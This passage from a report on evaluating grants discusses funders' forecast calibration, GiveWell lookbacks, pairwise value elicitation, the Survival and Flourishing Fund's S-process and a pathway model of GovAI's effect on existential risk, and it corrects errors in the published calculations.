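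A small amount of generous scoring could explain the whole advantage over always saying 50%. If an investigator marks a 70% forecast true when a stricter judge would have marked it false, the forecast's squared gap is 0.09 instead of 0.49. About 61 such cases among the 743, or 8%, would lower a true score of 0.25 to 0.217. There is no evidence that this happened, but outsiders can't rule it out. The funder could check by having a colleague rescore a random sample from the same notes.

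Another problem is that 602 of the 1,345 forecasts that had come due had no true-or-false score. Investigators had marked 115 of these as not assessed because the wording was vague, checking would take too long, or a condition had not been met. The other 487 were overdue, mostly because investigators were waiting to score them until the grant came up for renewal. The missing forecasts would need an average Brier score of about 0.29 to raise the overall average to 0.25. That seems unlikely, since the same people made them, but if they averaged 0.25, the overall score would be about 0.232.

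The results are also not all independent. If a grantee loses a key employee, several forecasts can turn out false at once, and with three to eight forecasts per write-up, the 743 may come from little more than a hundred grants. A quarter of the focus areas did no better than 0.25. Prieto doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tell how well investigators forecast the results of AI grants.

Investigators who choose their own questions have further ways to look accurate. They might avoid events that are hard to predict or, as a commenter suggested, forecast minor parts of a project because being wrong about them matters less. Prieto worried instead that investigators would spend the same effort on every forecast, since a mistake about something trivial worsens a Brier score as much as a mistake about something important. By 2022, Open Philanthropy was testing predictions suggested by other staff.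 But a colleague needs a lot of background to write a good question, and the investigator has little time to provide it.

Only 2% of the predictions were about something going badly, so Prieto couldn't test for optimism by comparing forecasts of good events with forecasts of bad ones. The table allows a rougher check. The average forecast is about 50% using the midpoint of each row, or about 55% using the upper end. Events happened 51% of the time, so investigators can't have been more than a few points too optimistic on average.

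An investigator who wants a grant approved also has a reason to inflate its chances, which a commenter suggested as a cause of the misses above 90%. But if investigators were exaggerating a lot, there should be more than eight forecasts in that range, and the forecasts between 50% and 70% should have come true less often than they did. The risk of exaggeration would probably grow if the forecasts mattered more. In his talk, Prieto said he was "very scared" of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. A funder that started ranking grants by their milestone forecasts should therefore have someone other than the grant's advocate make the forecasts.

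### Longer forecasts and later results

Open Philanthropy's longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as its shorter-range ones. This is surprising, because accuracy in the Good Judgment Project fell as the time until an event increased. The most likely reason is again the choice of questions. The Good Judgment Project's organisers chose its questions, so forecasters couldn't avoid the hard ones about distant events. On PredictionBook, a website where people forecast whatever they like, long-range forecasts have better scores than short-range ones.

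Investigators may be willing to forecast three years ahead only when they understand the process well. Forecasts about research can also have long horizons because nobody can score them until the work is finished. If a delay means a study takes three years instead of one, the forecast covers more time but isn't necessarily harder.

About half the predictions covered two years or less, and 13% covered four years or more. The organisation began recording forecasts in 2016, so none that had come due by the review covered much more than six years. A funder can use these results as evidence that investigators can forecast some events of their own choosing reasonably well three years ahead, but the results don't show how well they would do on a fixed list of questions.

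Prieto also found no sign that accuracy was improving over time, although one purpose of recording forecasts was to help investigators get better. Either the feedback wasn't helping or its effect was too small to detect. Most forecasts take a year or more to resolve, and some never do, so investigators learn slowly.

No later review seems to be public. Tereick (2024), who led the forecasting team, wrote that its internal work would be less public than its grantmaking, but that it would occasionally publish insights like Prieto's. Coefficient Giving closed its fund for outside forecasting projects in March 2026, but its grantmakers still often make predictions about their own grants. Given the horizons above, at least 1,000 of the forecasts not yet due in 2022 should have come due by now, enough to more than double the number of results.

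### GiveWell's forecasts and lookbacks

GiveWell (2017) was experimenting with forecasts about its grants but had not decided how often or how thoroughly to revisit them. It first examined them as a group in 2023. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports on 198 forecasts that had results, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023.

GiveWell's errors followed much the same pattern as Open Philanthropy's. On average, its researchers' forecasts were slightly too low when below 50% and slightly too high when above it. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened. GiveWell described its score as reasonable but didn't give a Brier score, so we can't compare its resolution with Open Philanthropy's.

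GiveWell also found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. In January 2022, it funded Evidence Action, a charity that installs chlorine dispensers near water points so that people can treat their drinking water. GiveWell forecast a 60% chance that, by April 2023, it would estimate the programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. By April 2023, GiveWell didn't have enough new data to update its estimate. The forecast was harder to score because it covered both what the new estimate would be and when GiveWell would make it.

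GiveWell planned to repeat the analysis every year, but no later one seems to be public. Since 2025, it has instead published "lookbacks", in which researchers revisit a grant, usually two or three years later, and compare a new estimate of its effects with the original. GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, says in *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) that such systematic comparisons are extremely rare among grantmakers.

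| Grant | What GiveWell expected | What it later estimated |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, payments for childhood vaccination in Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 |
| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A supplements in Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 |
| Evidence Action, chlorine dispensers | about half of people using the chlorine | about a sixth |
| Against Malaria Foundation, nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo | about a 25% fall in child mortality | very close to this |
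| Results for Development, pneumonia treatment in Tanzania | wider supply of the antibiotic amoxicillin | supply up from about 50% to 90% of health facilities |

The vaccination and vitamin A figures come from GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*. GiveWell also concluded that its 2021 grant to Fortify Health, a flour fortification charity, had been far more cost-effective than expected. It renewed its support with $10 million, according to its *May 2026 updates*.

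These are large errors for estimates that often draw on randomised trials. New Incentives had seemed close to GiveWell's minimum for funding, and Alex Cohen, who leads GiveWell's lookbacks, said rejecting it would have been a mistake. When an estimate of "8 times as good as cash" falls just below a cutoff of 10, a funder can easily forget that the estimate may be wrong by a factor of two.

The lookbacks are also estimates. For New Incentives, GiveWell combined new figures on costs and enrolment with older evidence about vaccines, rather than counting the deaths prevented. Less than two weeks after publishing its first lookbacks, it found a mistake that had lowered its estimate of the deaths averted by all its New Incentives funding from about 45,000 to 27,000. GiveWell also chose the first grants to review partly because they were large or could inform upcoming decisions, so they may not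 be typical.

The chlorine dispensers illustrate two problems with milestone forecasts. Evidence Action installed about as many dispensers as planned, so a forecast about installation would have come true even though only a third as many people used the chlorine as GiveWell had expected. The charity's monitoring had also shown much higher use. GiveWell found the discrepancy because it happened to fund a separate study in some of the same areas, and it then paid an outside group to repeat the measurements. It mostly blames departures from the monitoring protocol, such as the choice of which households to visit. If GiveWell had scored a forecast about use with the charity's figures alone, it could have wrongly concluded that the forecast had come true.

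AI-safety funders can't estimate deaths averted, but they could check many of the factors that caused GiveWell's surprises. The biggest surprises came from costs, how many people used a service, and what would have happened without the grant. For the proposed test of whether AI agents disable their monitoring software, a forecast of how many developers will be running it two years after publication would be more informative than a forecast of whether the team will publish it. The funder should also ask developers whether they run the test, rather than rely on the team's report.

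GiveWell tried to check the Tanzanian grant's counterfactual effect, which funders rarely manage to do. The government already wanted to supply more amoxicillin, so supply might have risen without the grant. GiveWell tracked several other medicines that the grant didn't target. Their supply rose more slowly, which suggests that the grant helped. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the government may have cared more about amoxicillin from the start. An AI-safety funder could similarly compare the adoption of a test it paid for with that of other safety tests published at about the same time.

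### Grants rated without forecasts

For grants closer to AI safety, the best public comparison is a retrospective on the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for longtermist projects. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, rated 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them and left out five more because of possible conflicts of interest. He searched briefly for public information about each grantee and judged how well the project had done compared with what he thought the fund could have expected.

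| Rating | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 23 grants, 11 (48%) met or exceeded expectations. Among the 17 with enough information to judge, the share was 65%. If the other six had also gone well, the share of all 23 would be 74%. Those six received more than a third of the money. Sempere followed up with some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing and found that they had unpublished or hard-to-find work.

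The 48% isn't comparable with the 51% of Open Philanthropy's predictions that came true, because Sempere rated whole projects against loose expectations, while Open Philanthropy's investigators scored specific events that they had chosen themselves. If a few projects are worth far more than the rest, a fund could do very well with an even lower success rate, so a rate near one half doesn't show that a fund chose badly. Sempere thought that the fund might have been taking the right amount of risk.

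Sempere's ratings also depended on proxies. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received a $39,000 grant. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant and 107,000 in the two years after it, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But Sempere noted that the videos' value depends on whether they lead people to become researchers or donors, or change society more broadly, and nobody had measured that.

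Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better than the others. A reviewer can use this information without stating any probabilities. If the fund had recorded a forecast for each grant, Sempere could have checked whether the forecasts helped predict results beyond what grantees' relevant experience already showed, although 17 rated grants would be too few for a firm answer.

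### The missing comparison

No funder appears to have published a comparison of grant decisions made with and without forecasts. When a forum commenter asked how the forecasts affected Open Philanthropy's decisions, Prieto wasn't sure and deferred to the decision makers, but he thought they treated predictions as one piece of evidence among others. In his talk, he said some staff saw little value in writing predictions, partly because of their "disconnect from decisions", and suggested that investigators might do better to forecast broad strategic questions.

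A funder with Open Philanthropy's process could test whether forecasts affect its grant decisions. Investigators could write predictions for every proposal, including weak ones, and the funder could hide the predictions from decision makers in a random half of the write-ups. If approvals and grant sizes followed the forecasts no more closely when decision makers could see them, the forecasts would not be improving the choice of grants, however accurate they were. If seeing the forecasts did change decisions, the funder would still have to judge whether the new decisions were better, perhaps by asking outside evaluators to rate the grants a few years later.

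## Trials that put values on longtermist grants and projects

In a few small trials, people have directly estimated the value of grants and research, which milestone forecasts don't measure. They mostly did this by judging how many times more valuable one grant or piece of research was than another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a related method to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year.

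### Turning comparisons into a scale

Moss (2022) argues in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* that asking how much better one item is than another is more concrete than asking what each is worth. *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics* traces the idea to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. However, giving a ratio of two items' values is harder than judging which item is better.

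Suppose a reviewer says that the proposed test of whether AI agents disable their monitoring software is worth 4 times as much as a training course, and that the course is worth 5 times as much as a seminar series. These ratios imply that the test is worth 20 times as much as the seminars, but when the funder asks the reviewer to compare those two directly, the reviewer says 10 times. At least one of the three stated ratios must be wrong, and the funder can't tell which from the ratios alone.

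One way to get a consistent scale is to spread the error evenly. The two answers differ by a factor of 2, so we divide each of the first two ratios by the cube root of 2 (about 1.26) and multiply the third by it.

| Comparison | Reviewer's ratio | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Test to course | 4 | 3.2 |
| Course to seminars | 5 | 4.0 |
| Test to seminars | 10 | 12.6 |

The course is now worth 4.0 times as much as the seminars, and the test 12.6 times as much. Out of 100 units of value, the test gets 71.7, the course 22.6 and the seminars 5.7. If the reviewer had made only the first two comparisons, the test would have seemed 20 times as valuable as the seminars, and nobody would have noticed a problem. A scale for *n* grants needs only *n* − 1 comparisons, but a funder needs extra ones to check the scale.

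An app that Sempere used handles inconsistency differently. It picks one item as the reference. For each other item, it finds every chain of comparisons that runs steadily up or down to the reference, and takes the geometric mean of the values those chains give. With the seminars as the reference, the test is worth √(20 × 10) = 14.1 times as much as the seminars, and the course 5 times as much. With the test as the reference, the course is worth 3.5 times as much as the seminars instead of 5. The choice of reference therefore changes the answer, which doesn't happen when we spread the error evenly.

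Real people were much less consistent than this reviewer. In Sempere's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, each spent one to two hours valuing 15 documents. These ranged from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory.

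The participants put the documents in fairly similar orders, but their value ratios were erratic. One participant's chain of comparisons implied that one document was worth 400 times as much as another, but when he compared the two directly, he answered 33. Another participant, who had paid particular attention to consistency, gave answers that implied a ratio of 10 when calculated one way and 50,000 when calculated another. The gap between the least and most valuable documents averaged 7.6 orders of magnitude across participants. It was 5.1 for one participant and 12.6 for another, so those two disagreed by a factor of about 30 million.

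A commenter defended a gap in value of 11 orders of magnitude between a short wiki entry and an influential book by guessing that the book had 100,000 times as many readers, a subject 1,000 times as important, and 1,000 times as many new ideas. These guesses could be right, but if each is ten times too high, their product is a thousand times too high.

If all the grants cost the same, a funder can choose well just by ranking them correctly by value. If costs differ, the funder also needs to know how many times more valuable one grant is than another. In this trial, the same person gave both 400 and 33 as estimates of how many times more valuable one project was than another. If the more valuable project cost 100 times as much, a funder would choose it based on the estimate of 400 but choose the cheaper one based on the estimate of 33.

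### Valuing Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI-safety grants

*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* describes a more realistic test of the method, which Sempere ran later in 2022. He asked six researchers to value the 2018 grants, choosing friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted and who already knew something about AI safety. At least four of them had also taken part in the trial with research documents.

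They estimated each grant's counterfactual value in hindsight, using what they now knew about its results.

Each participant first compared pairs of grants in the app, giving ranges such as "1 to 10 times as valuable" that they were supposed to be 90% sure of. They then built a tree of estimates, comparing each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent AI-alignment researcher. One participant guessed that such a year reduced existential risk by 0.03%. After seeing both sets of results, participants gave a best guess. About a month later they met for an hour to discuss their estimates, then divided roughly 100 units of value among the grants.

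Sempere's post says there were nine grants but lists only eight. The results show the missing one was scholarship support for Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov. For each grant, the last column of the table counts how many of the five participants who used both methods gave two ranges that did not overlap.

| Grant | Amount | Ranges that didn't overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford University, global politics of AI | $429,770 | 2 of 5 |
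| Cohen and Krasheninnikov, scholarships | not given | 2 of 5 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retraining programme | $150,000 | 2 of 5 |
| AI Impacts, general support | $100,000 | 2 of 5 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | $1,135,000 | 1 of 5 |
| Ought, general support | $525,000 | 3 of 5 |
| Stanford University, machine-learning security | $100,000 | 4 of 5 |
| Wilson Center, AI policy seminars | $400,000 | 2 of 5 |
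| UC Berkeley, AI safety research | $1,145,000 | 1 of 5 |

In total, people contradicted their own earlier range in 19 of 45 cases, which Sempere found very surprising. When two ranges don't overlap, at least one must miss the true value. So at least 19 of the 90 ranges, or 21%, were wrong, when only 10% should have been.

Some of these contradictions may come from the app's use of a geometric mean to combine answers, which doesn't work on a mixture of positive and negative numbers. Sempere hadn't allowed for grants with negative value, a serious limitation for AI-safety grants, since some could do harm. He also hadn't made clear whether the ranges should cover a grant's possible results or only its expected value, which may explain why many of the ranges were so narrow.

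Many participants attributed most of the value to a single grant. One attributed 71% to the Oxford grant, which supported the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and 21.2% to the scholarships, leaving 7.8% for the other seven grants, which together cost about $3.6 million. By this estimate, the Oxford grant did about 75 times as much good per dollar as those seven. A difference that large would matter a lot to a funder, but the estimate is one person's guess from before the discussion.

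The exercise took 20 to 40 hours, including Sempere's time, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. At $100 an hour, that is $260 to $490 per grant. In the earlier example of choosing one of ten proposals for a $150,000 grant, estimates were worth up to $850 per proposal if they added a good deal to the reviewers' impressions, and $190 if they mostly repeated them. The method would be worth its cost in the first case but not the second. Participants would need more time for grants they didn't already know.

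Sempere recommended the method for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements. For important decisions, he preferred to model how a project could affect existential risk, as he briefly did for GovAI. He still saw an advantage in recording results as relative values. If a funder decides that the future is ten times as large as it had thought, every absolute estimate changes, but the ratios between similar projects may stay the same.

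### Whether agreement means accuracy

After the discussion, the participants mostly agreed. For example, all six ranges for the Oxford grant overlapped. But overlap is a very weak test of agreement. One person's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost any other. Another's started at −16, which allows that the grant may have done harm, while a third person put its value at 41 or more.

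Changes in the questions may also explain some of the agreement. Participants accidentally gave means before the discussion and medians after it. For a skewed range of 1 to 1,000, the median is about 32 but the mean is about 290, so switching to medians removes many of the most extreme numbers. Dividing 100 units among nine grants also makes it awkward to say that one grant is worth 10,000 times as much as another, which is easy with ratios. The final results also contain errors, such as one participant's range of 250 to 320 for the fellowship, when that person's median was 35.

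Sempere considers the agreement a weak sign of accuracy. People who share what they know should end up closer to each other and to the truth, but social pressure can also bring their estimates together. The formula used earlier for averaging forecasts shows why agreement alone is weak evidence. Suppose the six participants were as good as the academics in Otis's study of policy experiments, so that each person's estimates correlated 0.45 with true value and 0.23 with anyone else's. If discussion then brought them into perfect agreement on the group's average, each person's correlation with true value would rise to 0.75. It would stay at 0.45 if they instead all adopted the view of the most confident member, who was no better than the others.

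Sempere suggested having another group value the same grants independently, which would help distinguish the two explanations. Under the same assumptions, the two groups' conclusions would have a correlation of 0.64 if each group averaged its members' views, but only 0.23 if each followed one person. Nine grants are too few to distinguish these two correlations reliably, so the test would need many more.

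The second group would also need different background material. Sempere's briefing for participants included some of his own opinions about the grants, which some participants complained about and others found useful. He wasn't very worried, because he had written the briefing in good faith and because anchoring may not matter if it leads people to accurate answers. A commenter replied that Sempere would naturally consider the anchor accurate, since the opinions were his own. The commenter is right. If everyone reads the same mistaken summary, they will agree on the same mistake, and a second group that reads it will appear to confirm their conclusions.

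One participant doubted that the comparisons had contributed to the agreement at all, and thought people had used common sense to move points between grants. If so, the discussion was useful but the elaborate methods before it weren't. Sempere could have tested this by having some people discuss the grants without making comparisons first. Even that test wouldn't show whether the methods help a funder choose new projects, because the participants knew about four years of results, and agreeing about past grants is easier than picking future ones.

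### Forecasting upvotes

Sempere ran an earlier trial, in 2020, in which people did have to judge projects in advance. Ten forecasters predicted how many upvotes each of 20 small projects he might carry out, such as reviewing two books on survey design, would get online. He carried out eight of them and published five. After a month, these had received 31, 49, 22, 20 and 27 upvotes.

The forecasters had some ability to tell which projects would be more popular, but they were generally too optimistic. Sempere also entered forecasts from several imaginary points of view, and one of these, the "Bent Cynic", beat every human participant. One commenter suggested that people overestimate how many upvotes a typical post gets because they mostly read the popular ones. In that case, lowering every forecast would have improved the scores but left the ranking unchanged. Five results are too few to judge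 how good that ranking was.

Upvotes were also a poor measure of a project's usefulness. The project that received 22 upvotes proposed a new cause for philanthropists, but Sempere happened to publish it on April Fools' Day among a series of joke proposals, so few people took it seriously. The 49 upvotes went to a follow-up post, while the original post got 20. He kept some historical research private because it was too sensitive and sent two other suggestions by email, so that work could not get upvotes, however useful it was.

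He also rated the value of 25 randomly chosen forum posts. Upvotes explained about 27% of the variation in his ratings, which implies a correlation of about 0.52. If his ratings were perfect, a funder who could predict upvotes exactly would get about half the gain of one who knew the true values, and a funder relying on real forecasts of upvotes would get less.

One forecaster blatantly entered high numbers for the projects they wanted Sempere to carry out. This is tempting whenever forecasts influence a choice. Forecasters were paid about $26 on average, and the risk of losing that would hardly discourage someone who badly wants a $150,000 grant to go ahead. Using the median forecast limits the distortion. If nine people predict about 30 upvotes and a tenth enters 200, the mean rises by 17 but the median barely changes.

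The forecasters' comments may have been more useful than their numbers. Some forecasters pointed out similar past work or warned of problems, and about $100 of the $259 that Sempere paid in rewards was for comments. A funder could ask reviewers for such comments without collecting forecasts, so this benefit is not a reason to collect them.

### Forecasting what evaluators will conclude

After the trial, Sempere thought it would have been better to predict the scores that several judges would give each finished project. Judges can recognise good work that few people have seen and ignore undeserved popularity.

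Jacob Lagerros and Ozzie Gooen had already tried a version of this in research. Forecasters predicted what probability the researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand would assign to various historical claims after investigating them. The aim was to get quick estimates for many more claims than she had time to check. If forecasters don't know which claims she will check, they have a reason to think about all of them.

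The same approach could save a funder a lot of time. Suppose a funder has 100 finished projects and evaluating each one properly takes 20 hours, or 2,000 hours in total. If five forecasters each spend half an hour on every project, and evaluators then examine ten projects at random, the total is 450 hours. The saving is worthwhile only if the forecasts predict the evaluators' verdicts well, and ten evaluations give only a rough idea of whether they do.

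Linch Zhang, then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, proposed in 2022 that funders apply this idea to new grants. Forecasters would predict how much a project would reduce existential risk, as judged five years after funding by a team of evaluators of a given quality working for a given number of hours. The funder would use the forecast as one of its main reasons for making or rejecting the grant. Zhang thought existing systems weren't ready for this and needed better software for large-scale forecasting and clearer categories for evaluators to use.

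The 2018 grants trial points to a more basic difficulty. If evaluators reach different conclusions when they switch from comparing pairs to building a tree, forecasters have to guess which method they will use as well as how the project will turn out. The funder should therefore choose the method in advance and, ideally, ask forecasters to predict the average verdict of several evaluators after they have discussed the project. Sempere had originally hoped to build a system to forecast how highly his first group of researchers would value new projects, but their inconsistent answers persuaded him to work first on better ways of obtaining and combining such values.

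Forecasts for rejected proposals can't be scored, because there is never a finished project to evaluate. Someone who wants a proposal rejected can therefore give it a very low forecast, which will never be scored if the proposal is rejected. A funder could counter this by reserving a little money for proposals chosen at random, which would also give it results for some projects it had expected to do badly. With 100 proposals and money for 20, it might fund 18 on merit and choose two by lottery. This loses some of the benefit of careful selection, so it makes most sense for a funder that will use the same forecasters for several years.

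As a simpler first step, grantmakers could record, before approving a grant, the value they expect to assign it three years later, as a single number with a range around it. A commenter on the 2018 trial proposed this partly because it makes clear what the range means. If the later numbers regularly fall outside the ranges, the grantmaker is overconfident, and the funder can use the size of the errors to decide how much to shrink future estimates.

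### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund already uses stated values to distribute real money, through an algorithm that follows each adviser's priorities in turn. The fund calls its advisers recommenders and its method the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". The example below shows how much two recommenders, Ana and Ben, value each additional $50,000 for two projects. Each has $100,000 to give.

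| Money for the project | Ana: monitoring test | Ana: training course | Ben: monitoring test | Ben: training course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $50,000 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Second $50,000 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Third $50,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ana goes first and gives $50,000 to the test. Ben would have done the same, but a second $50,000 for the test is worth only 3 to him, so he funds the course, which is worth 6. On their next turns, each gives another $50,000 to the same project as before, so both projects end up with $100,000. If Ben had gone first, the totals would have been the same, but each of them would have paid for half of both projects.

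Multiplying all of Ana's numbers by 1,000 would change nothing, because the algorithm uses only the order in which each person would spend the money. The S-process is therefore less sensitive to bad ratios than Sempere's scales. A recommender who can't decide whether one project is worth 33 or 400 times as much as another will often put the next dollar in the same place either way. But they must still judge how quickly a project's need for money declines, which depends on its budget and its other funders.

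The 2025 round had twelve recommenders, six on a main track and three each on tracks focused on fairness and freedom. Jaan Tallinn, whose money they were allocating, stated how much he valued deferring to each of them and could make final adjustments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that the round recommended $34.33 million, well above the planned $10–20 million. About $29 million of this was for AI (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 2025). The three recommenders on the freedom track directed almost $14 million instead of the planned $2–4 million.

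The tracks often backed different organisations. The freedom track recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety research group, while the main track recommended $46,000. The main track recommended $1,423,000 for SecureDNA, which works on biosecurity, while the freedom track recommended $77,000. These figures probably reflect real disagreement, but they don't measure it exactly, because the tracks had different budgets and a recommender has less reason to fund a project when someone else is already doing so.

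Taking turns favours projects that at least one person loves. The fund partly balanced this with a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which allocated $3.58 million using the average of everyone's stated values. FAR AI, an AI-safety research organisation, received $676,000 this way but only $243,000 from the three tracks combined. The size of each person's numbers affects these averages, so the inconsistencies in Sempere's trials are more of a concern here.

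For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million across all its rounds and tracks. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes working as a recommender that year, for the fourth time. Recommenders had a nominal 30 hours for more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes each. Mowshowitz spent more time than that, as he had in earlier rounds, but still felt short of time and thought the process was "clearly breaking down". Participants in the 2018 grants trial spent roughly 13 to 33 minutes on each grant and still contradicted themselves often.

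Mowshowitz also found it hard to express many conflicting considerations as a single marginal value. He accepted another participant's specific criticisms of the process but still viewed it positively overall. He isn't a neutral judge, since he agreed to be an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, a joint funding scheme that also uses the S-process. Evaluators there receive 2% of the money that funders allocate on their advice.

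The new platform fixes some of the problems he described. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field, and funders who want the same project share its cost instead of taking turns. In an example from *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), one funder is willing to give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their total budgets, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. But the 2% fee could create a new problem by rewarding evaluators more for sounding convincing than for being accurate. An evaluator whom funders trust with $3 million earns $60,000 whether or not the projects turn out well.

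Both systems also include something close to a bet on evaluators' verdicts. Lightcone Commons reimburses people for immediate grants when the next round funds the same project, and Habryka encourages funders to give more to people if evaluators later rate their early grants highly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has similar early payments, called speculation grants. In 2025, seven of the organisations it recommended had already received more in speculation grants than the round recommended for them, by $590,000 in total. That total leaves out organisations that got no recommendation, so it can't show how well the people making speculation grants predicted the evaluators' views.

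Lightcone Commons has settled its first round of grants, and its developers' earlier S-process software has helped distribute more than $100 million. Nobody seems to have compared the resulting grants with those the same recommenders would have chosen by ordinary discussion. The fund could at least test how stable the recommenders' valuations are. A few weeks after a round, it could ask each recommender to value 20 randomly chosen applications again without seeing their earlier answers, then rerun the algorithm. If much of the money moved to different projects, the original allocation would have depended heavily on what they happened to think that day.

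## Models that trace a project's effect on existential risk

A pathway model requires the modeller to explain how a project would do good, which a reviewer doesn't have to do when saying that one grant is worth four times as much as another. The modeller splits the project's route to impact into steps, estimates the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, multiplies the probabilities, and compares the result with the project's cost.

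Take the proposed test of whether AI agents disable their monitoring software. Suppose the $150,000 grant raises the chance that a leading AI company runs the test from 10% to 14%. If a company runs it, there is a 5% chance that it exposes a dangerous model. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the company holds the model back, and a 1% chance that holding it back prevents an existential catastrophe. Then

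reduction in existential risk = 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.00001

This is a tenth of a basis point, so the grant costs $1.5 million per basis point. The figure is a partial estimate because it covers only one route to impact and doesn't include the value of the future the grant protects.

A funder can eventually score a milestone forecast, which covers one early step, but can score almost none of the estimates in this pathway model. Nobody can check the rise from 10% to 14% because it is a counterfactual effect. The next two steps can be checked only if the earlier ones happen, and nobody will ever observe the 1%. If the correct figure is 0.01%, the cost is $150 million per basis point, even if the other forecasts were accurate.

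### A quick model of GovAI

Sempere sketched a pathway model for GovAI, which Open Philanthropy supported through a 2018 grant to Oxford. He estimated a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, before 2030. He put the chance that this would happen in Britain, if it happened at all, at 30%, and the chance that a British AGI would be built by DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, at 90%. He guessed that GovAI's work raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%.

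Sempere reported the result as about 0.081%, or 8.1 basis points. His inputs actually give twice that:

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 0.00162 = 0.162%

One gets 0.081% only by also multiplying by the initial 50%. That would be a mistake, because the five-point rise is already the change in the probability of a good outcome.

He then replaced the single numbers with ranges that he was 90% sure of, and lowered some of his guesses as he did so. Each range from *a* to *b* stands for a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Its mean is

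mean = √(a × b) × exp(s²/2), where s = ln(b/a) / 3.29

For a rise of 0.1 to 10 percentage points, √(a × b) is 1 point and *s* is 1.40, so the mean is 2.7 points. Sempere's code also rules out probabilities above 100%, which lowers the mean to 2.6 points.

| Input | Single guess | Range | Mean of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9.0% |
| Built in Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25% |
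| Built by DeepMind | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89% |
| Rise in the chance of a good outcome | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.6 points |

When inputs are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so the simulation can be checked by hand. The four means multiply to 0.052%, or 0.056% without the limit at 100%. Sempere's post gives 0.52%, which is ten times too high and looks like a misplaced decimal point.

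The ranges had lowered his estimate to about a third, but because of these mistakes he thought they had raised it about sixfold, and wrote that a gap of about an order of magnitude was no surprise. The post then uses yet another figure, 0.72%, to work out what GovAI is worth. Linch Zhang had guessed that funders should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, which would make 0.72% worth $7.2 billion to $72 billion. At 0.052%, the range is $520 million to $5.2 billion.

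That is still far more than GovAI's budget, so if Sempere's inputs were right, his conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity still holds. But the correction could easily move GovAI below a project that had seemed a third as valuable.

Sempere recommended explicit pathways partly because others can scrutinise and challenge their parts. The errors in his calculation illustrate this, since readers can find them by recomputing the result from his inputs. If he had stated only that GovAI was worth 71% of the 2018 grants, nobody could have checked the figure. But publishing a calculation doesn't ensure that anyone checks it. Before using a model like this, a funder should have a second person recompute the result from the inputs, which takes minutes for a chain of four numbers.

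Sempere based the five-point rise mostly on Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, having become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. He called this way of estimating it very crude. The model also omits any influence GovAI might have on AGI built after 2030, outside Britain or by another company, and any chance that GovAI did harm.

A pathway model uses sequence thinking, in which one chain of reasoning determines the answer. In an essay for GiveWell, Karnofsky wrote that sequence thinking is highly useful for reflection and discussion because it makes assumptions explicit, but that cluster thinking is better for reaching good conclusions about what to do. The GovAI model is much better suited to reflection and discussion than to deciding what to do.

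### Finding the inputs that matter

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's result changes when its inputs change. The simplest version moves one input from the bottom of its range to the top and keeps the others fixed. In the GovAI model, this changes the result by a factor of 100 for the rise in the chance of a good outcome, 30 for the chance of AGI before 2030, 5 for the chance that it happens in Britain, and 1.25 for DeepMind's share.

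Another version compares how much each input contributes to the overall uncertainty. With independent lognormal inputs, each contribution is proportional to *s*². The rise in the chance of a good outcome accounts for 60% of the total and AGI before 2030 for 33%. DeepMind's share accounts for well under 1%, so further research on it would barely reduce the overall uncertainty. Combining all four ranges gives a reduction in risk of about 0.0006% to 0.2%, with a median of 0.011%. The mean is five times the median because a few very favourable combinations raise it.

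The input that contributes the most uncertainty is also the one that nobody can ever check against what happens. This is probably common in pathway models, because people can look up evidence about the early steps but have to guess the final ones.

### Counting research years

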